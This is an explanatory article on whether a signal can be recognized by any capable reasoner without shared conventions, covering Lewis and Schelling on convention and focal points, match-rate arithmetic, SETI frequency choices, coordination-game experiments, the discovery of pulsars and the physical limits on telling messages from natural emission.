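# Can a signal be made recognizable to any capable reasoner without shared conventions?

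## What a signal must do when nothing has been agreed

Signalling without shared conventions is the problem of getting a message to a receiver that the sender has never met and knows only to be intelligent. For example, a radio astronomer who aims a transmitter at a planet of another star does not know which frequency anyone there listens to, or whether they would take a train of pulses for a message or for an unfamiliar sort of star. The listeners have no English or Morse code, and they may have nothing that works like an alphabet. People who design interstellar messages hope that some signals can get through anyway, because any capable reasoner would find them, see that someone had made them on purpose and work out what they mean. A capable reasoner here is an agent able to do general mathematics and science, with nothing further assumed about its body, culture or training.

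### Why an ordinary code needs a convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems: situations in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way, to everyone's benefit. Traffic is the everyday case. Drivers in the United States keep to the right. Keeping left would serve as well, and each driver keeps right because the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. Take a regularity R in what the members of a population P do whenever a situation S comes up. R is a convention when five conditions hold in every instance of S, and when it is common knowledge in P that they hold:

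1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person prefers that all follow R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Each person would equally prefer that all follow some other regularity R′, provided that at least all but one did, where nobody could follow R and R′ at once.

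Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Everyone breathes, but breathing is not a convention, because nothing else would do the same job. In short, a convention is a regularity that people or machines follow because they expect each other to follow it, when another regularity would have worked as well.

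A convention doesn't have to begin with an agreement. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that language began when elders who could not yet speak met and voted to call a cow a cow, and Lewis's account requires no such meeting. On Lewis's account, a convention can start by chance, by agreement or because one option stood out, and precedent then keeps it going. Two strangers from the same town have agreed on nothing and still share thousands of conventions. The astronomer has to plan for the much more unusual case in which sender and receiver share no conventions at all.

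Lewis's example of a code comes from the start of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether the British soldiers are staying in, setting out by land or setting out by water. Paul Revere does not know, and must go home, warn people of an attack by land or warn them of one by water. The sexton can hang no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. There are six ways to pair the three situations one to one with the three signals, and any of them works perfectly if both men use it. If they have agreed on nothing and each picks a pairing at random, and the three situations are equally likely, Revere does the right thing one time in three, which is no better than guessing without looking at the lanterns.

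In an account from around 1798, which Boston 1775's *How the Signal Lanterns Started to Glow in American Culture* (2018) quotes, the historical Revere recalled agreeing beforehand with a Colonel Conant and other men in Charlestown that two lanterns would mean water and one would mean land. Lewis's version simplifies the history, since by Revere's account the men in Charlestown were to read the lanterns. Without that agreement, a watcher might still have guessed that a dark steeple meant no attack, since the steeple was dark on most nights. Such a guess relies on a focal point, an option that both sides pick because each expects it to stand out to the other.

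First contact meets almost none of Lewis's conditions for a convention. It has no precedent, and the two sides do not form a population in which anything could be common knowledge. The sender therefore needs a choice that strangers would arrive at separately. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains conventions by the weight of precedent alone. On her account, loosening a stuck jar by putting it in hot water is not a convention, even though people copy the trick from their parents, because it catches on through its merits. Unconnected societies could each discover it, whereas they would be unlikely to hit separately on the same convention. A signal that needed no convention would have to be discoverable in the same way.

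No signal may be completely free of convention. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees, measured by how likely a given outcome was to emerge, and that almost everything is at least a little conventional. If she is right, a sender can reduce the arbitrary choices in a message but should not expect to remove them all. A sender may also fail to notice some of these choices. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one, so its members follow conventions without suspecting that alternatives exist.

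### Four tasks

The receiver must find the signal among everything else that reaches it, recognize that someone produced it deliberately, parse its form (which features count, and where each unit begins and ends), and understand its content.

The lanterns show how each task can fail even when the other three succeed. A watcher who knows the code by heart but looks at the wrong steeple never finds the signal. If he looks at the right steeple, he may mistake the two lights for workmen mending a bell. He may also know that the lights are a signal, and what one and two stand for, but if the sexton shows a lantern, covers it and shows another, he cannot tell whether that means "two" or "one" sent twice. A passer-by may notice the lights, realize that somebody hung them there on purpose and count them correctly, but not know that two means water.

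Several writers have made nearly the same distinctions. In a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), reposted online as *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, Douglas Hofstadter separates a frame message (this is a message), an outer message (how to decode it) and an inner message (what the sender wanted to convey). Someone who picks up a sealed bottle on a beach and sees dry paper inside has the frame message before reading a word. Recognizing the characters on the paper as Japanese gives the outer message, and the inner message may be a poem or a call for help. A sender cannot simply enclose decoding instructions, because the receiver must first work out how to read them without the sender's help. A line reading "this message is in Japanese" written in Japanese is useless to anyone who cannot read the language, and translating it into other languages only helps a finder who recognizes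 one of them.

Parsing is the easiest of the four tasks to overlook, because readers of a familiar script do it without noticing. Richard Saint-Gelais, who applies the theory of signs to interstellar messages in a chapter of Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), notes that "please" is the same word whether a speaker shouts it or whispers it. A listener who did not know English could not tell that whispering doesn't change the word. Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i, and a tourist who sees the dotless one may at first take it for a printing error. After seeing it enough times, the tourist will suspect that it is a separate letter.

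Astronomers could get stuck at this same stage. Vakoch explains in the volume's introduction that they can detect a weak radio signal by adding up what a telescope collects over a long period, but this can smooth away the rapid variations that carry the content. Observers would then know that another civilization exists but have no message to read.

A signal that is only partly understood can do harm. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports on a panel that designed warnings to last 10,000 years at a radioactive waste store in New Mexico. The panel graded its messages by how much they conveyed. The lowest level was "Something manmade is here", the next added that it was dangerous, and the higher levels explained what, when and why. A visitor who understood only the lowest level might start digging. Two of the four teams that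 had earlier studied possible future societies advised leaving the site unmarked to avoid attracting curious people. One of the two teams that designed the markers, whose members included the radio astronomer Frank Drake, disagreed, arguing that people already mined and drilled for oil nearby and would come anyway.

### What the two sides already share

Saint-Gelais concludes that every message relies on some assumptions, since marks work as a sign only for a reader who brings assumptions to them. The phrase "without shared conventions" is therefore incomplete until one adds what the sender and the reader do share. A four-point scale is enough to sort most cases.

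When nothing has been agreed, the sender and receiver share only the ability to reason. They may have different senses and surroundings, and may not have worked out the same mathematics. In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) considered roughly this case for computers, asking whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully "without any common language or background". Hofstadter raised the possibility that certain patterns have "universal triggering power", so that every intelligence would respond to them in the same way. He also saw that this claim easily becomes circular, since it is true by definition if only beings that read the message as humans do count as intelligent. Avoiding the circularity requires a test of intelligence that does not refer to the message. One candidate is competence in mathematics and science.

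The next things reasoners might share are mathematics and the physical world. Two civilizations with radio telescopes can observe some of the same objects. McConnell (2021) argues in *Communicating With Aliens* that any species able to build an interstellar link must understand astronomy and information theory, so a picture of a nebula visible to both sides could help the receiver calibrate the images in a message. Inner experience is harder to convey, and McConnell suggests that the receiver might understand a diagram of a sugar molecule without ever connecting it with sweetness. The interstellar message designers' hope concerns capable reasoners like these, who have only their competence and their universe in common.

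Further up, the two sides share a culture or, if they are AI models, training data. Examples are two people from one country who have never met, and two language models whose developers trained them on much the same public text. Saying that such a pair has no conventions can only mean that they have made no special arrangement for the occasion. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) discuss the well-known puzzle of where to meet a friend lost in New York. They point out that the options have names that mean something to both friends because of their common background, and that the puzzle would be quite different without the names.

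Two copies of one AI model with identical weights are at the top of the scale. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The copies share every habit, even the most arbitrary. Given the same input, they compute the same probabilities for what to write next, though in practice they often work from different inputs. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) describes AI agents that exchanged answers on a public wiki and apparently came from a single developer. That would put them high on the scale whether or not they were exact copies.

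Real cases often fall between the points. The people the New Mexico markers are meant to warn will have human bodies and probably human facial expressions, which one design team planned to use, but they may not know any language spoken today. Zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation at the first meeting between agents that were developed separately, is harder to place. In the usual setting, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the designers may agree on a learning algorithm, but their agents have no common labels for actions or observations. Suppose two robots are on a collision course, and each comes from a training run in which swerving left and swerving right worked equally well. Nothing ensures that both runs settled on the same side. The robots share a method and a task, which the astronomer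 can't count on, but they lack the common names for things that any two New Yorkers have.

It also matters whether the two sides know what they share. A sender cannot plan around a habit it shares with the receiver if it has no reason to think the receiver has it. Even common knowledge of the task is a large assumption to make about strangers. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) notes that earlier work in the field made this assumption in Lewis's sense, in which each side knows the task, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

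Evidence from one part of the scale does not apply to another without an argument for why it should. If two physics students can decode each other's puzzles, that is some evidence about people with similar schooling, but only weak evidence about readers on another planet.

### From radio telescopes to AI agents

The question first came up for interstellar messages because radio gave people a way to reach beings with whom they shared no history. On 8 April 1960, Drake pointed an 85-foot telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, at two Sun-like stars. He tuned it to 1420 megahertz, the emission frequency of hydrogen, hoping that astronomers elsewhere would think of the same frequency. A signal may take centuries or millennia to arrive, so the two sides cannot settle a code by asking each other questions. Message designers have therefore tried to build languages that a reader could learn from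 the message alone.

The problem returned in a more practical form with computers. Juba and Sudan observed in 2008 that engineers had to write software for every pair of devices that needed to talk, and that the growing variety of devices made this a burden. Learning systems also pick up conventions that no engineer chose. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes how agents that train together tend to form "arbitrary handshakes", which work within the team but fail with agents from a separate training run, even if it used the same algorithm. Agents from different developers increasingly meet without any joint training. Unlike the astronomer's listeners, they can answer one another within seconds, and many of them have learned from the same human writing.

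## Choosing the same place to signal without agreeing on it

A receiver cannot recognize or read a signal that it never looks at. Radio astronomers must choose a frequency, a direction and a time, and they hear nothing unless the sender's choices match. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied the human version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband wants to go where his wife will expect him, even if he would rather wait somewhere else, and she is trying to work out what he will expect of her. Schelling thought such couples have a good chance of meeting, because the store may contain a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. He called such a place a focal point, and many writers now call it a Schelling point. Salience is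 the quality that makes it stand out from the other options.

### What stands out, and to whom

Schelling tried such puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. In a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the upper left corner. When people had to write the same positive number as everyone else, two-fifths wrote 1. For a meeting in New York City with no place or time given, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

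An option has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to find a partner with the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads. If there are three equally good houses, two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting, even though a house may be more eye-catching than a crossroads.

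Prominence also depends on who is choosing. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained why so many people had chosen Grand Central. Many of those he asked were Yale students in the 1950s, when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges, and students met their dates under the clock at the station's information desk. In *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (2020), the astronomer Jason Wright describes a 2006 television programme in which teams of strangers had to find each other in New York. They succeeded within hours, but they met at the Empire State Building and in Times Square rather than at Grand Central.

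Schelling concluded that finding a focal point "may depend on imagination more than on logic". If so, a capable reasoner could miss the focal point we choose, because its imagination may be nothing like ours.

A more careful experiment separated what stands out to a person from what that person expects to stand out to someone else. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked two groups of people the same open questions but gave them different instructions. People in one group could answer however they liked. Those in the other were told that each of them had a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never know, and that their aim was to give the same answer as that partner. Geurts (2015) reproduces the instructions and results in *Common salience*.

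| Task | Commonest answers when answering freely | Commonest answers when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Name any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Write down any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Write down any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
| Write down any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% |

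With flowers, people who were trying to match chose the existing favourite even more often. With colours, the order reversed. Numbers are the most telling case, because fewer than one person in twenty wrote 1 when answering freely, but two in five did when they had to match. Someone who only tried to guess a stranger's favourite number would have had little reason to write 1. Many people seem to have looked instead for a number that a simple rule picks out, and 1 is where counting starts. The sender of an interstellar signal similarly has to choose a frequency that a stranger could also single out, rather than the one that suits the sender.

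### The match rate

The match rate is the chance that two agents choosing independently pick the same option. Suppose there are N options, and each agent of a certain kind picks option i with probability pᵢ. Two agents of that kind both pick option i with probability pᵢ², so their match rate is

p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N².

If the second agent is of another kind and picks option i with probability qᵢ, the match rate is

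p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Nq_N.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares people with AI models using the coordination index, a version of the first formula. The index is the chance that two different members of an actual group made the same choice. For Schelling's heads and tails it is about 75%, compared with 50% for tossing coins. For the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, the sum of squares gives at most about a 6% chance that two people would write down the same year when choosing freely, and at least a 38% chance when trying to match.

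A high match rate within one kind of agent is weak evidence of how often that kind will match with another. Suppose there are three options, X, Y and Z. Agents of kind A pick X 80% of the time, and Y and Z 10% of the time each. Agents of kind B pick Y 80% of the time, and X and Z 10% each. Two A agents match with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and so do two B agents. An A and a B match with probability 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.17, about half the one-in-three chance they would have if they picked at random.

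The mixed match rate can never exceed the average of the two same-kind rates. That average is higher by half the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is zero when the two kinds choose in exactly the same proportions and positive otherwise. Schelling's respondents and those of Mehta and colleagues were matching with people much like themselves, so their scores are evidence about same-kind rates, but a message to another civilization depends on the mixed rate.

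### When nothing tells the options apart

A focal point requires some difference between the options that both agents can describe. Suppose N options differ only in their labels, and the two agents do not share the labels. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, point out that a player then has no reason to aim for the option it calls T, since its partner may use T for a different option. Whatever rule an agent applies to its own labels, its partner's choice is equally likely to be any of the N options, so they match with probability exactly 1/N. With ten such options, two agents match one time in ten, however capable they are. Two copies of an AI model that see the options in the same order can match more often, but only because the order gives them shared labels.

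Options often fall into groups whose members are interchangeable, and agents can then aim for the smallest group. If two agents aim for the same group of k options, they match with probability 1/k, so a group of one guarantees a match. This is why Schelling's players did well with a single house and badly with many crossroads.

Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested whether people find such an option when only reasoning reveals it. They used a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white, with one white sector between the two black ones. The experimenters turned the disc at random between choices and flipped it half the time, so players could not use "top" or "clockwise" to pick out a sector. Two players who both choose black match half the time. If both choose the white sector between the black ones, they always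 match, because there is only one.

When people played against themselves, choosing once and then again after the disc had moved, 17 of 30 picked the unique sector on their first choice. When other people played with a partner, 11 of 30 did. With samples this small, the gap could be chance, but the evidence became much stronger when Blume and Gneezy added 80 more people who had played with a partner, only 18 of whom picked the unique sector. Some players apparently saw the answer but doubted that their partner would. Their doubt was reasonable, because if everyone else picks a black sector at random, the unique sector is the better bet only when more than a third of partners will choose it.

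People did worse on harder versions. When the two black sectors were side by side, the unique sector was the white one opposite them. Of 30 people, 8 found it alone and 4 chose it with a partner. In an earlier experiment with nine sectors, nobody chose the unique one. A capable reasoner might find the unique sector on all these discs at a glance, but it would still need reason to think its partner had found it too.

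Some philosophers doubt that even perfect reasoners could use a focal point. Margaret Gilbert argues, in Geurts's summary, that nobody has a reason to choose an option just because it stands out. It is worth choosing only if the other player will choose it, and the other player faces the same question, so neither can reach that choice by reasoning alone. Geurts answers that real reasoners have limits and that it is rational for them to take each other's limits into account. Goyal and Janssen describe another solution, in which each player works out which plan would be best for the pair and then does its part. This needs no convention, but it works reliably only when a single plan is best.

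Past choices can create such a plan. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players who face the same problem repeatedly and use precedents as focal points. Suppose there are three options with no shared labels, and each player can see which one the other took. In the first round both choose at random. If they match, which happens one time in three, they keep choosing that option. If they miss, they can't coordinate on "the option I took", because that is a different option for each player, but both can identify the one that neither took. Both choose it in the second round and keep to it. They are therefore certain to match by the second round, without ever sharing a name for any option.

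The trick depends on having three options. With two, a miss leaves no option untouched, and the players miss again if both stay or both switch. They can only keep choosing at random until they match, and the chance that they still haven't matched after n rounds is 1/2ⁿ. With four options, a miss leaves two untouched, and the players have no way to tell those two apart. Goyal and Janssen show that for two options, for four, and for six or more, several plans are equally good, so the players need an earlier convention to settle on one. For instance, two players who have just matched on one of two options could repeat it or alternate between the two.

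Even the rule "do the same again" assumes that both players describe their options in the same way. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in which, as one player sees it, the other's words for the two options swap meanings at a certain moment. If each player "repeats" their last action after that moment, they choose different options, and each accuses the other of having changed. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that history can help agents coordinate only if they describe it in the same way.

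### Frequencies and clocks for strangers in space

Neither side in interstellar signalling can quickly try again, so both have to choose using what they can already observe. Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, narrowed the choice by elimination. Only electromagnetic waves seemed practical for crossing the galaxy. Planetary atmospheres probably absorb frequencies below about 1 megahertz and many of those above about 30,000 megahertz, and signals near visible light would need either enormous power or very complicated equipment. That left a wide band of radio frequencies, including the 1420-megahertz hydrogen line that Drake tuned to the following year. Cocconi and Morrison called this line "a unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. They added that radio astronomers would build sensitive receivers for it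 early on, and that a sender would expect them to. This last step concerns what one side expects of the other, and Schelling himself cited the proposal as an example of a focal point.

Choosing the hydrogen line still leaves a range of frequencies to search, because the motion of sender and receiver shifts the signal up or down. Cocconi and Morrison allowed for a shift of about 300 kilohertz either way. Breakthrough Listen, a present-day search project, divides the spectrum into channels 2.7 hertz wide, so that range covers about 220,000 channels. A sender could correct for its motion, but both sides would have to pick the same reference point for measuring it. Wright lists several sensible candidates, including the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation that fills the universe), the centre of mass of the galaxy and that of the solar system.

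Hydrogen also drowns out signals at its own frequency. Its natural emission is strong towards the plane of the galaxy, so Cocconi and Morrison supposed that a sender in that direction would move to the edge of the hydrogen line. Later writers proposed multiplying the frequency by a number that mathematicians anywhere would know. The hydrogen frequency times π is about 4462 megahertz, where no such line would interfere and a strong, narrow signal would look deliberate. But a sender might instead double the frequency or multiply it by 2π.

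Other astronomers favour a band over a single line. The "water hole" runs from the hydrogen line to the lines of hydroxyl, a molecule of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, at roughly 1600 to 1700 megahertz. The galaxy and the atmosphere are both fairly quiet there. Hydrogen and hydroxyl combine to make water, and the engineer Bernard Oliver liked the idea of different species meeting there as animals do at water holes on the savannah. Any radio astronomer could discover the low noise, but the link with water would mean most to species that drink water. The band narrows the search, but it is still about 100 million Breakthrough Listen channels wide.

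Wright looked for a standard that depends on no particular atom. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck combined the speed of light c, the gravitational constant G and the quantum constant ħ into natural units, which he thought would keep their meaning for extraterrestrial cultures. One of them is the Planck time, t_P = √(ħG/c⁵). A signal whose frequency came straight from it would have far more energy per photon than any light ever observed, and space would be opaque to it. Wright therefore scales the frequency down by repeated multiplication with the fine-structure constant α, a pure number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. This gives a "comb" of frequencies,

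νₙ = αⁿ / (2π t_P), for whole numbers n.

The thirteenth tooth of the comb is orange light with a wavelength of about 610 nanometres. The fifteenth is at 26.158 gigahertz and the sixteenth at 190.89 megahertz, and radio telescopes can observe at both frequencies.

Wright acknowledges that the comb depends on many choices, and that changing any of them moves its teeth. Physicists often use ħ, but other people write the same laws with h, which is 2π times larger. The scaling number could be e, the base of natural logarithms, instead of α. The unit of charge inside α could be that of a quark, which is a third of the electron's. Another species might work in half-steps of n, or have extra factors of 2 or 3 in its constants. Wright also notes that an observational astronomer would find the spectral lines of atoms and molecules more obvious, while a theoretical physicist would choose the constants.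 Civilizations that think like the astronomer and the theorist are like kinds A and B above, in that each matches its own kind well but not the other.

Civilizations could also use a supernova to coordinate when they signal. One that sees the explosion could transmit at once, expecting others to have recorded it too. Listeners on Earth can calculate when such a signal would reach them. Its delay after they saw the explosion, in years, is the distance from the supernova to the sender, plus the distance from the sender to Earth, minus the distance from the supernova to Earth, all in light years. If those distances are 990, 30 and 1000, the signal arrives 20 years after the supernova's light. In any given year, the stars whose signals would be arriving lie on an ellipsoid with Earth and the supernova at its two foci, so observers know which stars to watch. The method depends on the sender having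 chosen the same supernova and transmitted without delay.

### Whether a longer list of natural choices helps

Every proposal of this kind adds to the list of frequencies that somebody finds natural, which makes it harder for both sides to choose the same one, just as extra crossroads would on one of Schelling's maps. If a hundred candidates are equally appealing and each side uses just one, the chance of a match is 1/100. Wright offers four alternative sets of frequencies besides his original comb. He concedes that there is no very strong argument for preferring his comb to older proposals, and that a great many equally compelling frequencies probably have yet to be proposed.

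Wright's defence begins with the fact that both sides can make more than one choice. Suppose the sender transmits on ten of the hundred frequencies, the receiver listens to ten, and both choose at random. The chance that they share at least one is about 67%. Each frequency then gets only a tenth of the sender's power, but the receiver can easily cover more frequencies because modern equipment listens to billions of channels at once. Wright also suggests searching for combs with any spacing, so the receiver wouldn't have to guess which constants the sender prefers.

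A list of special frequencies is useful even when receivers can scan billions of channels, because no telescope covers the whole spectrum and somebody has to decide which instruments to build and where to point them. A shorter search can also pick up weaker signals. Among billions of channels, some will show a strong spike by chance, and Breakthrough Listen typically ignores anything less than 25 standard deviations above the noise. An optical search of about 45,000 channels could use a threshold of about 7. Wright expects that checking only two or three special frequencies in each band would improve sensitivity several-fold. The gain is probably smaller than those counts suggest, because uncertainty about G and the sender's frame of reference spreads each special frequency over a range of channels. At 26.158 gigahertz, the uncertainty Wright gives, 2 to 5 kilometres per second, covers well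 over 100,000 channels of Breakthrough Listen's width.

Even so, a list shortens the work a great deal. A hundred candidates, each blurred over 100,000 channels, fill 1% of a survey of a billion channels. Checking them first beats checking the same number of channels at random if there is more than a 1% chance that they include the sender's frequency. Wright compares this to New York, where teams did better to visit landmarks than to wander the streets. But those teams knew that their partners had heard of the Empire State Building, and no one has a comparable estimate for strangers in space. Wright says it is hard to tell which parts of our physics are universal, which reflect how humans think and which are accidents of its history. He suggests that mathematicians, physicists and anthropologists might look for a measure of simplicity that every scientific tradition would share. Such a measure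 could rank the candidates instead of just adding more.

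## Telling a deliberate signal from a natural pattern

A listener can tune to the right frequency at the right time and still mistake a deliberate signal for a star's natural emission. The listener has to infer that somebody made the signal, and did so to communicate. The second inference can fail even between two people in the same room. In The Psychologist, Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, gives the example of tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. People often tilt cups for other reasons, so something about this tilt has to show that it is a request. Eye contact usually helps, and Scott-Phillips wanted to know whether people could communicate without it.

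### A game with no channel for messages

Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, built a computer game that removes such cues. Two players each move a stick man around their own box of four squares, and the program randomly colours each square red, blue, green or yellow. Both players see both men move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. The pair scores a point when both men finish the round on the same colour, and the boxes always have at least one colour in common. The players can communicate only by moving, but they also have to move to reach a square. A player with no red must therefore show this with movements that the partner won't mistake for ordinary travel.

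Twelve pairs played for 40 minutes, and each pair's final score was its longest run of points. Seven pairs managed to communicate and scored between 14 and 83. The other five scored between 3 and 7.

In five of the seven successful pairs, both players first fell into the habit of going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. When one of them had no red, that player moved back and forth or ran a loop around the box instead of going straight to a square. The partner expected a direct trip to red, so the odd movement looked meaningful, and the partner tried another colour. After enough of these rounds, the pair settled on a second colour, such as blue, as the meaning of the movement. They then easily developed symbols for the remaining colours. In the other two pairs, one player invented a whole code, such as a different number of moves for each colour, and kept using it until the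 partner understood it.

To test whether the habit mattered, the researchers ran the game with twelve new pairs and one hidden change. A colour that had just scored was never in both boxes in the next round, so always going to red was no longer a good strategy. Only two pairs succeeded, although any code from the original game would have worked just as well.

Across both versions, a player in 17 pairs tried to mark a movement as a signal. Six of these pairs already had a default colour when the player tried this, and the partner recognized the signal in all six, compared with three of the other eleven. These counts may miss some partners who recognized a signal but never understood it, because the researchers counted a signal as recognized only if the pair went on to build a code from it.

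The default colour helped because it gave each player an expectation that the other could break. One pair succeeded by using a roundabout route to a square as a signal. Without the default colour, that route would have looked like the aimless wandering of players who hadn't yet worked out the game. The players also knew that they had a human partner who wanted to score, whereas an astronomer looking at a point in the sky cannot assume there is a partner at all.

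### Departing from the efficient course

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that onlookers reason in a similar way. They showed people a moving point, told them it represented a walker, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path strayed from the shortest route, the more communicative people judged it, and repeating a movement strengthened this judgment. When the researchers added borders that explained the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7.

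They also showed videos of hand movements to Americans and to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. When a movement was repeated and unlike anything a person would do for a practical purpose, American viewers inferred that someone else was in the room 95% of the time, and Tsimane' viewers 79%. The inference is not limited to one culture, but all these viewers knew what human hands are normally used for.

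On this account, people compare how likely a movement would be if the person had a practical goal with how likely it would be if they were trying to communicate. Astronomers can make the same comparison for radio sources, but they have to work out from physics what a natural source would do, and they may not know every natural process that could affect it.

### The first pulsar

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed what she called "scruff" on the charts of a new radio telescope. Bell Burnell, in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1977), recalls that a faster recording in late November showed evenly spaced pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, first thought they must be man-made, since nothing as large as a star seemed able to pulse so fast. But the timing of the source's appearances matched the stars' daily motion across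 the sky rather than people's working hours. The team ruled out radar bouncing off the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building nearby. Colleagues detected the pulses with another telescope, and a further measurement placed the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

If the pulses came from a planet orbiting its own sun, their spacing should have changed as the planet moved. Hewish looked for this change and found only the effect of the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it very unlikely that two civilizations would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal to Earth. Her argument works because separate civilizations had no particular reason to choose that frequency. They might well choose the hydrogen line, so a second source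 there would have been much weaker evidence against the alien explanation.

Astronomy's *Feb. 24, 1968* (2026) recounts that the team's first paper tentatively identified the sources as oscillating white dwarfs or neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars. The sources turned out to be rapidly spinning neutron stars. Their regular pulses had looked artificial because nobody had yet thought of a natural object that could produce them.

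### Prime numbers and pure tones

Message designers like to open with prime numbers because nobody has found a natural radio source that emits them. Universe Today describes one message, containing music from the Sónar festival, that begins with the primes up to 193, and says natural processes almost certainly could not produce such a signal. But Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), points out that generating primes is simple enough for a vast range of systems to do without intelligence. If separate sources pulsed every 2, 3, 4, 5 seconds and so on, all starting together, then after the first second exactly one would pulse at each prime-numbered second and two or more at every other. Such a set of sources is implausible, so a run of primes up to 193 would still be striking. The first few primes would be much weaker evidence of a deliberate signal, since many other sequences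 also begin 2, 3, 5.

Narrow bandwidth has firmer support from physics as a sign of a deliberate signal. Atoms in a gas cloud move at different speeds, and each atom's motion slightly shifts the frequency of its emission, so the cloud always emits over a range of frequencies. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) puts the narrowest natural bandwidth at roughly one part in a million of the frequency, or about 1.4 kilohertz at the hydrogen line. Margot's group searches at a resolution of 3 hertz and has attributed all of the roughly 100 million narrow signals it has detected to human technology.

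A narrow signal is therefore good evidence of a transmitter, but not of a message. Margot has sent more than 85 hours of powerful single-frequency signals into space for radar studies. Anyone on another planet who detected these signals would have found technology, even though nobody was trying to contact them.

Astronomers can also disagree about how narrow a signal must be to rule out a natural cause. The "Wow! signal", which a telescope in Ohio recorded near the hydrogen line in 1977, is a famous candidate for an alien transmission. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, cites it as a warning, because other researchers have since proposed that cold hydrogen clouds could produce such a signal. It never met Margot's standard, since it was about ten times wider than the limit.

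### The price of being noticed

Margot calls narrowband signals poor at encoding information but excellent as beacons. Every kind of message involves this tradeoff between carrying information and being recognizable. If a reader can predict part of a message from the rest, the sender could have left that part out. Once the sender has removed everything predictable, each binary digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever came before it, so the message looks like a series of coin tosses to a reader without the code.

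Lachmann, Newman and Moore proved in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (2004) that if electromagnetic radiation carries as much information as possible for a fixed amount of energy, a receiver who doesn't know the code cannot tell it from a natural glow. Information has the same formula as entropy in the physics of heat, so maximizing either one for a fixed energy gives the same spectrum, that of a black body (an ideal hot object). Any pattern that distinguished the transmission from a natural glow would mean that the sender could have coded the message more efficiently.

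This result does not hold for a beacon whose sender doesn't know where the receivers are, because the sender then cannot use the direction of the photons to carry information. The best spectrum is then that of a one-dimensional black body, with intensity proportional to ε/(e^(ε/T) − 1), where ε is the photon energy and T is the temperature in units of energy. An ordinary black body has ε³ in the numerator instead of ε. The two spectra are easy to tell apart, and most astronomical bodies approximately follow the ordinary formula, so even a perfectly efficient broadcast might look odd. Hippke adds in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) that a practical sender would avoid frequencies that interstellar gas absorbs, which would leave sharp edges in the spectrum where a natural source would fade gradually.

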